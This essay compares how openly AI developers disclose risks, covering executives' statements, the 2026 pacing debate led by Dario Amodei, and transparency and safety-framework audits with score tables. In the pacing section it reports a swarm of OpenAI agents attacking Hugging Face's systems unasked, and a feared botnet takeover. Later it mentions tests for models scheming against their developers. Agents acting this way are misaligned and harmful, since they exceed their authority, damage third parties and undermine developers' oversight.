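The gap between what a leader says and what the company says is widest at xAI. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would "kill us all", and in 2024 put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2025 he said that AI, not people, would be in charge in the long term. In 2026 he repeated the warning that AI could kill everyone to jurors in his lawsuit against Altman, where alarm about AI may have helped his case. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that xAI does not tell the public about extreme risks in its corporate communications.

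Musk's record is probably good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, since he was saying the same thing nine years before he founded xAI. It is much weaker evidence that xAI is candid, because his warnings are about AI in general and a customer could not learn from them how dangerous the next Grok model might be.

### Mistral and the Chinese companies

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has rejected talk of extreme risk for years. He told Le Monde in February 2026 that warnings about it are often "distraction tactics", and that the biggest near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote. He also accused some large companies of using exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would raise their rivals' costs and shut out smaller competitors. In 2024 he had called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at most mental work, a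 "pseudo-religious endeavor". The Future of Life Institute gives these remarks as examples of leaders dismissing extreme risk.

If Mensch believes what he says, he is being candid. His opinions do suit his interests, because Mistral is one of the smaller competitors he describes and strict rules could hurt it more than its American rivals. But the companies he accuses have the opposite interests, and their opinions suit those equally well. His most useful claim is that there is little scientific evidence for existential risk, including for the idea that language models can help make bioweapons. Researchers can test the part about bioweapons, but they can't do much with an argument about whether other people's beliefs resemble a religion.

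DeepSeek's silence is harder to interpret, because the company may not be free to speak. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had instructed it "not to engage with the media without approval", and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seldom appears in public. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a large state-backed technology conference that year that AI would eventually free people from work entirely and that this would "shake society to its core". Although he was optimistic about the technology itself, he was pessimistic about its effects. His statement was unusually gloomy for a representative of any company, though officials could presumably tolerate it at such an event.

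The unravelling argument, that buyers should read a seller's silence as bad news, assumes the seller was free to speak. Where a government restricts speech, silence reveals little about what a company believes. Chinese rules also require AI service providers to report some misuse and unlawful content to the authorities, as the Future of Life Institute notes, so officials may know things the public does not.

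Z.ai shows that Chinese executives have some freedom to discuss catastrophic risks in public. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, and both he and the chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. Z.ai's own communications still rarely mention catastrophe, and Alibaba Cloud and its leaders rarely discuss the subject. The institute's evidence doesn't list any chief executive of an American developer in this comparison as a signatory of the call for a ban.

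### The papers of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown in June 2026 papers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Daily Sabah compared the two papers. Anthropic called the scenario plausible but uncertain and warned of a "loss of control". OpenAI predicted it would arrive by March 2028 and presented it as a goal, because an automated researcher could speed up scientific discovery. It argued that society would make AI safe as it had made cars safe, with the equivalents of seatbelts, speed limits and driving licences.

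OpenAI's forecast is more specific about timing, since anyone can check in March 2028 whether it came true, but it gives a date for a new capability, not an estimate of danger. Anthropic's paper was more candid about what might go wrong, though less specific about timing.

The companies also differed over how to pause or slow development. Anthropic proposed an international system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, compared this to wanting the option of a brake in a car. OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Daily Sabah noted that OpenAI had been suggesting something similar since 2023, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Meanwhile, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow-moving political institutions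 to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, observed that in the same two weeks both companies released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would sideline its competitors, and LeCun has argued similarly. The timing is weak evidence of whether the warnings are sincere, since companies would tend to issue both sincere warnings and marketing when they release new models.

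### "For too long the industry lied"

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked outright for slower progress and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

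That is one of the most concrete warnings any chief executive has given. It includes a mechanism, a time frame and a rough cost, though again no probability. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He deserves some credit for this admission against interest, because readers might otherwise have blamed OpenAI alone.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones.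 He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

The day after the essay appeared, Amodei made a more serious accusation, that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) took its headline from the remark. According to Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), the interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, had asked what he would tell someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT at home and is afraid. Amodei replied that there were real dangers and that companies had wanted to present the technology as positively as possible. He said Anthropic had never done this, but too much of the industry had. According to Infobae, no head of a frontier laboratory had used the word "lied" about the industry before.

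A company lies about a risk only if it knows of the risk and denies it. The public record doesn't support Amodei's charge of lying very well. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all spoken openly of catastrophe, and Altman and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Mensch and LeCun had denied the danger, but so consistently that they probably believe what they say. The charge would be more plausible if Amodei meant that some executives had stayed worried in private while beginning to sound cheerful in public, but neither Infobae nor Cooperativa reports him naming a company or offering evidence of that.

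A company that makes this accusation also makes itself look good, as the invented developer Pellworth did when it claimed to be the only careful one. The accusation may still be true, and Anthropic has warned of extreme risks more consistently than most of its competitors.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that same week. He wrote that AI developers sincerely believe the technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He said many senior executives and researchers tone down what they tell the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Cooperativa, which reported this, does not say whom he meant. If he is right, the industry is more worried than its public statements suggest, and this may be true of Anthropic as well. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than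 I disagree with him", according to International Business Times, though he did not concede that Anthropic had misled anyone.

Amodei also told CBS that he was not comfortable with a private company building this technology and would favour some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, Infobae reports. The remark is unusual for a chief executive, but he risked little by making it, since no such body exists to take over the job.

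### How rivals answered

Altman agreed within a day or so that "we need to pace the frontier", and said his staff had been discussing it for weeks. He promised outside evaluators the same access that Amodei had offered. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward". Amazon, which also develops AI models, was less enthusiastic. A spokesperson said the company saw no need to choose between progress and safety. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* collected these replies.

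These statements commit the speakers to very different things. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk had outlined no policy of his own. Musk could have written his three words without reading the plan. Altman's promise about evaluators is a stronger commitment than his agreement in principle, because outsiders can see whether the evaluators arrive.

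The strongest objection came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that many developers use to train their models. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that he called AI leaders irresponsible for frightening the public. Huang suggested to CBS that some companies asking for a slowdown wanted protection from legal liability. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to Financial Express. Amodei's essay does say that some forms of coordination between competitors are "legally challenging" and would need government support, but Huang was complaining about a separate issue, responsibility for harm.

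Huang has an interest too, because Nvidia profits when developers build more and faster, and it would probably lose sales in a slowdown. His suspicion of other people's motives may be justified, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic could gain from them should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

His remarks also show how easily reporting can change a quotation. He told CBS that 2030 would not be the end of the world and that there was "0% chance" of it, in response to the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hong's summary left out the date and gave a zero per cent chance of AI doomsday. Huang may well believe the broader claim too, since Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported him saying days later that existential fears were "not grounded on science". But predicting that the world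 will survive four more years is much easier than predicting that AI will never destroy it. Neither prediction rules out a disaster that kills a million people and leaves everyone else alive.

Dina (2026) argued in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang's message had hardened, because he had said weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The change looks smaller given what he said in between. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* that on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Huang took a call from President Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and assured Trump that nobody would slow the industry down. It also reported that at the same event he praised Coxon's courage and said laboratories could slow or suspend their own work if they were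 losing control of it. A day later he urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

These statements are compatible if Huang thinks a company in trouble should stop, but governments and rivals should not stop everyone else. A reader who saw only one statement would get the wrong idea of his position.

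### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes one possible limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The progressive news site also quoted politicians who want an outright ban, and it judged the plan more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

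Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is stronger evidence of concern about risk than an essay because it costs the company more, though outsiders can't easily tell how much it cost or whether training would otherwise have started on time.

The essay's view of pausing does not fit easily with Anthropic's June proposal for a system to suspend frontier development worldwide. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that he continued to think stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he valued the technology's benefits, and he believed that people could build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added. His fear about authoritarian states matches Anthropic's condition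 in June that no competitor should exploit a pause. The word "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the proposal, unless he meant only a pause under present conditions.

The essay's optimism about building AI safely also drew criticism. Amodei wrote that with the right choices developers could make the risks "very small". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that he has to believe it because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. That strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", is to build frontier models carefully and so push competitors to copy the company's safety practices. It would be a poor plan if careful developers were almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as careless ones. The public would like to know Anthropic's internal estimate of how much difference that care makes.

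### Comparing the texts systematically

Quotations from interviews depend on who asked the questions, what they asked, and which remarks a compiler kept. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking the same kinds of document from each company against a fixed set of questions. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno did this at George Washington University for OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The study covers the rights and welfare of individual users, so it bears on everyday harms, not extreme risk.

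The researchers searched each company's website, including its blog and terms of use, for answers to six questions, such as whether the company defines responsible AI and whether it explains how it handles users who talk about harming themselves. They then read the technical documents, using software to find terms such as "safety" and "rights", and judged each passage in context instead of counting words. They did this work in December 2025 and January 2026. The table gives some of their results.

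| Company | Responsible AI on its website | Policy on self-harm | Policy on hate speech | User welfare in technical documents | User rights in technical documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Discussed | Yes | Yes | Discussed | Limited |
| OpenAI | Discussed as safety and alignment | Yes | Yes | Discussed | Limited |
| xAI | Not discussed | No | No | Limited | Not discussed |
| DeepSeek | Not discussed | Yes | Yes | Limited | Not discussed |

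None of the four websites identified who was accountable for responsible AI. The technical documents described how the companies had built their models but explained little about how they changed them to deal with risks to users. Google and OpenAI wrote most about safeguards for individuals, including privacy and psychological harm.

Aaronson and Moreno also put five questions to an older and a newer chatbot from each company, including one about what it does when a user is in severe distress. Some answers had changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 described AI systems as having responsibilities to users, while Gemini 3 assigned those responsibilities to developers. OpenAI's GPT-4o said it might disengage from a persistently abusive user, and GPT-5 said it would do so only when absolutely necessary. These answers are the study's weakest evidence about candour because, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge,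 companies do not design chatbots to give verified information about their own systems. A reassuring answer may therefore reflect little of what the company does.

The sample of four companies is small, and the two researchers do not claim it is representative. They credit each of their tables to one person, and another reader might have classified some of the documents differently, particularly where the verdict was "limited". Still, the comparison shows a difference between xAI's website and its technical documents that a list of Musk's quotations would miss. The website did not discuss responsible AI, but the technical documents described a framework for managing the risk of severe, large-scale harms. Few customers are likely to open those documents, which contain little about protecting the person using the chatbot.

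## Audits of what companies publish about their models

Aaronson and Moreno's comparison of four companies is a small example of a checklist audit. In a larger one, researchers list specific facts that a developer could publish, collect what each developer has published, and give a point for each fact they find. They don't need to know what anyone at the company believes, so they can score a company whose leaders never give interviews, but the score leaves out anything that isn't on their list.

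### How researchers score a company

The best-known audit of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other universities published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A foundation model is a large AI model used to build many different products. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern how the company distributes and monitors it.

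The researchers wrote the indicators in early 2025 and had outside experts review them. They then asked 23 companies to submit reports answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, did not reply, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. According to Wan and colleagues, one company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

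Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI submitted nothing, but the researchers considered them too important to leave out and compiled reports on them from public documents. The researchers also ran an AI agent on the same task. It found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but a person had to remove its irrelevant findings.

Two members of the team scored every answer separately and agreed on 89 per cent of them. Agreement on yes-or-no questions is partly luck, but this rate is far better than chance. The first round of scores averaged about 31, and two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57 per cent of the time.

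The companies then saw their scores and could correct them or publish more. On average, each company clarified or changed about 19 answers and gained nearly ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

Google's answer to the first indicator shows how strict the scoring can be. The researchers asked which of seven methods it had used to acquire training data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or paying people to create it. Google replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and then described its data, beginning with the words "for example". Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave it no point because it had not answered in terms of the seven methods, and because "for example" left it unclear whether the description was complete. The researchers had supplied a sample answer in which an imaginary company names the three methods it uses and, unlike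 Google, also says which it does not use, namely human-made data and data from its own products.

However, similar wording can earn a point on one question and none on another. Google used almost the same sentence about filtering its training data in two neighbouring answers. It earned a point on the question about the purpose of the filtering but none on the question about the methods, because the list of methods might again have been incomplete.

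Some of the scoring rules reward candour. For example, on the pay and conditions of the workers who label training data, a company gets the point if it admits that it does not know. But a company that openly refuses to disclose information scores no better than one that says nothing, even though the refusal tells readers that the company has the information and is withholding it. Google got zero where it withheld several facts about its data, citing security, and so did Anthropic on the 27 of 100 indicators where it declared information proprietary.

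### What the index found about risk

Five indicators cover the risks of the model itself. A company earns one point each for listing the risks it considered, publishing at release the results of its pre-release tests for them, providing enough material for outsiders to rerun the tests, disclosing which outside bodies examined the model before release, and naming the contractors that evaluated its risks. On average, the 13 companies earned 32 per cent of these points. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three out of five; Google, Meta and DeepSeek each earned one; and Alibaba, Mistral and xAI earned none.

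The researchers asked whether each company had tested its model's capabilities before release and published the results at release, then asked the same question about the model's risks. Twelve of the 13 companies earned the point for capabilities, but only four earned it for risks: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas published risk results could expose a company to lawsuits from people the model harms. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Nine companies list the risks they considered, which is of little use to a plaintiff's lawyer, but far fewer publish the test results, which might show that the company knew of a particular fault. A company may also have no results to publish, or no customers who ask for them, and the scores don't distinguish between these reasons. Fear of lawsuits can't be the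 whole explanation, because IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI published their results although American courts can hear claims against them as easily as against Google and Meta.

Eight of the 13 companies list the safeguards they trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of how well these work, and none publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle, and their marks on individual indicators were also similar. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. Coordination may not be necessary, since companies that watch the same rivals and fear the same lawsuits will often make the same choices. Companies can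 also match because they disclose little. Midjourney and xAI matched on 88 indicators, mostly because each earned only 14 points.

### How much of the fall was real

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open. Stanford University (2025), which gave the 2025 average as 40, cautioned that the criteria had changed. The set of companies assessed had also changed, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of how much this affected the average.

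| Step | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies scored in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine of them that were scored again in 2025, at their 2024 scores | About 55 |
| The same nine at their 2025 scores | 49 |
| Those nine plus Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored for the first time | 41 |

About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from changes in the set of companies scored. The five companies that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5. Only about six points of the fall occurred among companies in both editions.

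Some of those six points reflect the new questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The way the researchers gathered information also changed. All nine companies submitted their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The average score of the seven that submitted reports both times fell by less than two points, but some companies' scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29.

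The scores therefore don't show that the whole industry became more secretive, but some of the largest developers did disclose less. The best evidence comes from comparing what a company wrote on the same subject in each year, because stricter scoring can't explain why information disappeared. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a supplier. Other changes concern safety more directly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detects misuse and warns, suspends or bans the people responsible, whereas its card for o3 covered enforcement in much less detail. Meta published a list of the harmful behaviours it tried to prevent in Llama 2, including help with terrorism and advice on self-harm, but nothing similar for Llama 4.

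Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because the company submitted no report in 2025 and its flagship had changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

The 2025 scores are also becoming outdated, because they cover the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, all of which have successors. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it. These summaries would raise the scores, but the public would learn little more from them about dangerous behaviour.

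### Promises in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks deal with extreme risk more directly than most of the index's questions do. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has audited 12 frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how the auditors based 65 criteria on practice in AI and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with the auditors' reasoning and quotations from the framework, so a company that disputes a score can point to the passage it thinks the auditors misread.

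Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The audit holds a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, and the auditors accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also calculated that a company that copied the best competitor on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one AI company already does.

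All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Suppose Pellworth, the invented developer, promised to keep the yearly chance that its model helps someone kill a thousand people below one in 100,000. The public could debate whether that was low enough. If Pellworth promised only to prevent unacceptable harm, outsiders would not know what it had decided to tolerate. Dario Amodei's public statements about the odds of catastrophe also omit a figure for acceptable risk, and a framework would be a natural place to publish one.

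The frameworks also leave companies much discretion over the most important decisions. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. A California law meant to make frameworks binding may encourage this vagueness. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but as Stelling and colleagues observe, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers will prefer a promise to do whatever seems appropriate, since it is almost impossible to break.

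The auditors also found that companies had weakened some commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some cited what competitors were doing. These changes are a retreat on safety but not necessarily on candour, because a company that no longer intends to pause alone would mislead people by leaving the pledge in place. The most candid course would be to publish the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. The auditors similarly complain about missing change logs.

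An audit of frameworks measures only written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not follow them. Similar verdicts from several audits also do not necessarily confirm one another independently. The ratings covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) also came from SaferAI and also used 65 criteria. They ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, as the Future of Life Institute noted, and rated every company's risk management weak or very weak. The institute's own AI Safety Index assesses frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so it would tend to show the same gaps.

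### System cards that come late, thin or not at all

A framework describes what a company will do with its models in general, while a system card should report what the company found in a particular model. Within a few weeks in spring 2025, three of the largest developers gave critics reason to complain about their system cards.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a report about the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2025) that failures to publish such reports were disappointing because the companies had promised them, first to the Biden administration in 2023 and then under a G7 code of conduct. A Google spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

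Google published a technical report weeks after the launch, but experts complained that it lacked important safety details (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). Google publishes such reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage, and it reserves some safety findings for a separate audit. Waiting until a model is finished is less reasonable when the public is already using it than when only testers have access, which would justify the wait. Users face the same risks whether or not the company calls the model experimental. The delay probably explains why Google is not among the four companies that the Transparency Index credits with publishing risk results at release.

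Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism, Fortune reported. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many tests. This argument has some merit, because a weaker model is usually less dangerous than a stronger one the company has already examined. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the improvements had brought GPT-4.1 closer to that level.

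SB 53 has since made it harder for a company to use this excuse in California. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer cannot exempt a large model by arguing that more capable ones exist. A model trained with less computing power can still fall outside the law, however capable it is.

Of the eight companies compared here that the Transparency Index covers, only Anthropic and OpenAI published risk results for their flagship models at release in 2025, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and reported how well their safeguards worked. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. Google's reporting may have improved in the meantime, but the grades are only indirect evidence of this because the panel was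 grading how thoroughly companies test their models, not how promptly they publish the results.

The panel singled out Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, and OpenAI's use of outside testers. Alibaba was relatively open about its models' misbehaviour, even though the Transparency Index had given it no points for risk disclosure the year before, which shows that overall totals can mislead.

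The public can learn more from what a card contains than from how quickly it appears, especially if the results embarrass the company. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about how its products affect users' mental health, citing the addendum on sensitive conversations that OpenAI published to its GPT-5 system card. Reporting such effects is close to an admission against interest. OpenAI faces lawsuits over users' suicides, which give it a reason to keep quiet and perhaps another reason to show that it has looked into the problem.

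The Transparency Index has no indicator for that subject, so OpenAI earned no points for it. IBM earned a point for publishing its model's results on seven kinds of harm, which all fell between 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. IBM deserved the point under the rules, but because any published result earns it, the point doesn't show whether a company is willing to report bad results or had only good ones to report.

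### Do two scorecards agree?

If the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index's information-sharing grade both measured openness about risk, they should rank companies in roughly the same order. Eight companies appear in both, since the Transparency Index does not cover Z.ai. In the table, companies with equal grades each get the average of their tied ranks. The last column counts only the Transparency Index's 17 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release.

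| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Rank | Information-sharing grade, 2026 | Rank | Points on risks, safeguards and monitoring (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | B+ | 1 | 11 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | B- | 2.5 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | B- | 2.5 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | D- | 7.5 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | D+ | 4 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | D | 5.5 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | D- | 7.5 | 4 |
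| xAI | 14 | 8 | D | 5.5 | 0 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Squaring the difference between each company's two ranks and adding up the results gives 20.5 here. The standard formula for eight companies then gives 1 − (6 × 20.5) / (8 × 63), or 0.76, and adjusting for the tied grades lowers this to 0.75. Two unrelated rankings of eight companies would match this closely, or be this close to opposite, less than one time in 20.

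Nearly all of the agreement between the two scorecards comes from both ranking Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five companies. Among those five, the correlation is about zero, so whether xAI looks more open than DeepSeek depends on which scorecard one reads.

DeepSeek causes the largest disagreement, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. It gains points on the Transparency Index for technical openness. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model and describes how the model is built. It also earned 44 per cent of the points on computing power, where Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. Little of this concerns danger, and DeepSeek has only 2 of the 17 points in the last column.

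Technical detail counts for much less in the information-sharing grade. Two of its ten indicators cover a company's written instructions to its models and its rules for their behaviour. Five cover voluntary steps: reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process, signing the EU's code of practice, making the safety commitments agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit, answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey, and endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The other three cover incident reports, openness about extreme risk, and engagement with safety legislation.

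This list probably explains why xAI ranks higher with the institute than with the Stanford researchers. xAI has signed part of the EU's code and published a safety framework, and DeepSeek has done neither. The institute's later cutoff may also have helped xAI. The Transparency Index examined Grok 3, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026, which gave xAI another year to publish more.

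Taking part in a voluntary scheme is an uncertain sign of candour. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects the Hiroshima reports through a common questionnaire, so they are easier to compare than safety frameworks, which each company organises as it likes. But companies write their own answers and can complete the questionnaire without disclosing anything uncomfortable.

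Anthropic leads OpenAI by 11 points overall, but in the last column, which covers the questions most closely related to danger, OpenAI leads by one point because it gives a fuller description of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find faults. Mistral does better in this column than in either ranking, mainly because it earned three of the seven points for monitoring. A one-point difference means little, but the scores on these questions are a better guide than the total to how openly a company discusses danger.

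### Do checklists reward paperwork?

Critics can argue that checklist audits reward companies for filling in forms, and the Transparency Index offers some support. The seven companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Scores rose further in the reply stage, at least partly because companies learned what was missing. IBM, which scored a record 95 points, formatted almost all its answers like the researchers' examples.

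However, the companies that submit reports may simply be more open. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on what a company has already released publicly, such as its terms of use or the model itself, so filling in the form could not raise its score. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Greater openness seems to explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

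Companies earn points on the index for specific answers to its questions, and very little for length alone. Google wrote a long paragraph of good principles about its labelling workers and scored zero for it because it did not disclose what they were paid or where they lived. Anthropic came fourth without submitting a report, though its staff did discuss its scores with the researchers at length. A company that wanted to look open without revealing anything would find specific answers fairly hard to fake.

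A more serious problem is that only 17 of the 100 indicators cover risks, safeguards and monitoring, so a company could in principle score 83 without earning a point on any of those 17. People interested in copyright or energy use have good reason to want the other indicators. The index was never presented as a measure of candour about danger, but journalists and lobbyists usually quote the total score.

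IBM's score of 95 does not mean it is twice as candid about risk as Anthropic. IBM sells mainly to businesses that want this kind of documentation, and it says the model it reported on cost about $10 million in total. A company with a modest model has fewer secrets that rivals would want and probably fewer frightening test results. Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers disclosed and say did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this because the team has published the answers and the reasons for the scores.

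Low scores for risk disclosure are easier to interpret than high ones. A company that earns all five points may still have left out the result that most worried its staff. But when two people and a search agent looked through xAI's public documents in 2025, they found nothing that earned any of the five points. The company may have had good reasons for this, or no test results to publish, but the public could have learned very little from those documents about which dangers it had looked for in Grok 3.

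## Grades from an expert panel: the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index relies on experts who read the evidence about each company, decide for themselves what matters most, and give a letter grade. They can consider whether a company kept a pledge, whereas a checklist gives the same point for signing it either way. Their grades are harder to check than a checklist, because outsiders can't see how a reviewer got from the evidence to the letter.

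### How the panel reached its grades

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for the fourth edition of the index (July 2026), mainly by how capable their models were, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the leading group when the institute chose the companies in April, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing heavily.

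The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, press reports and test results available by 3 June 2026. They also sent every company a survey about things companies seldom publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in the past.

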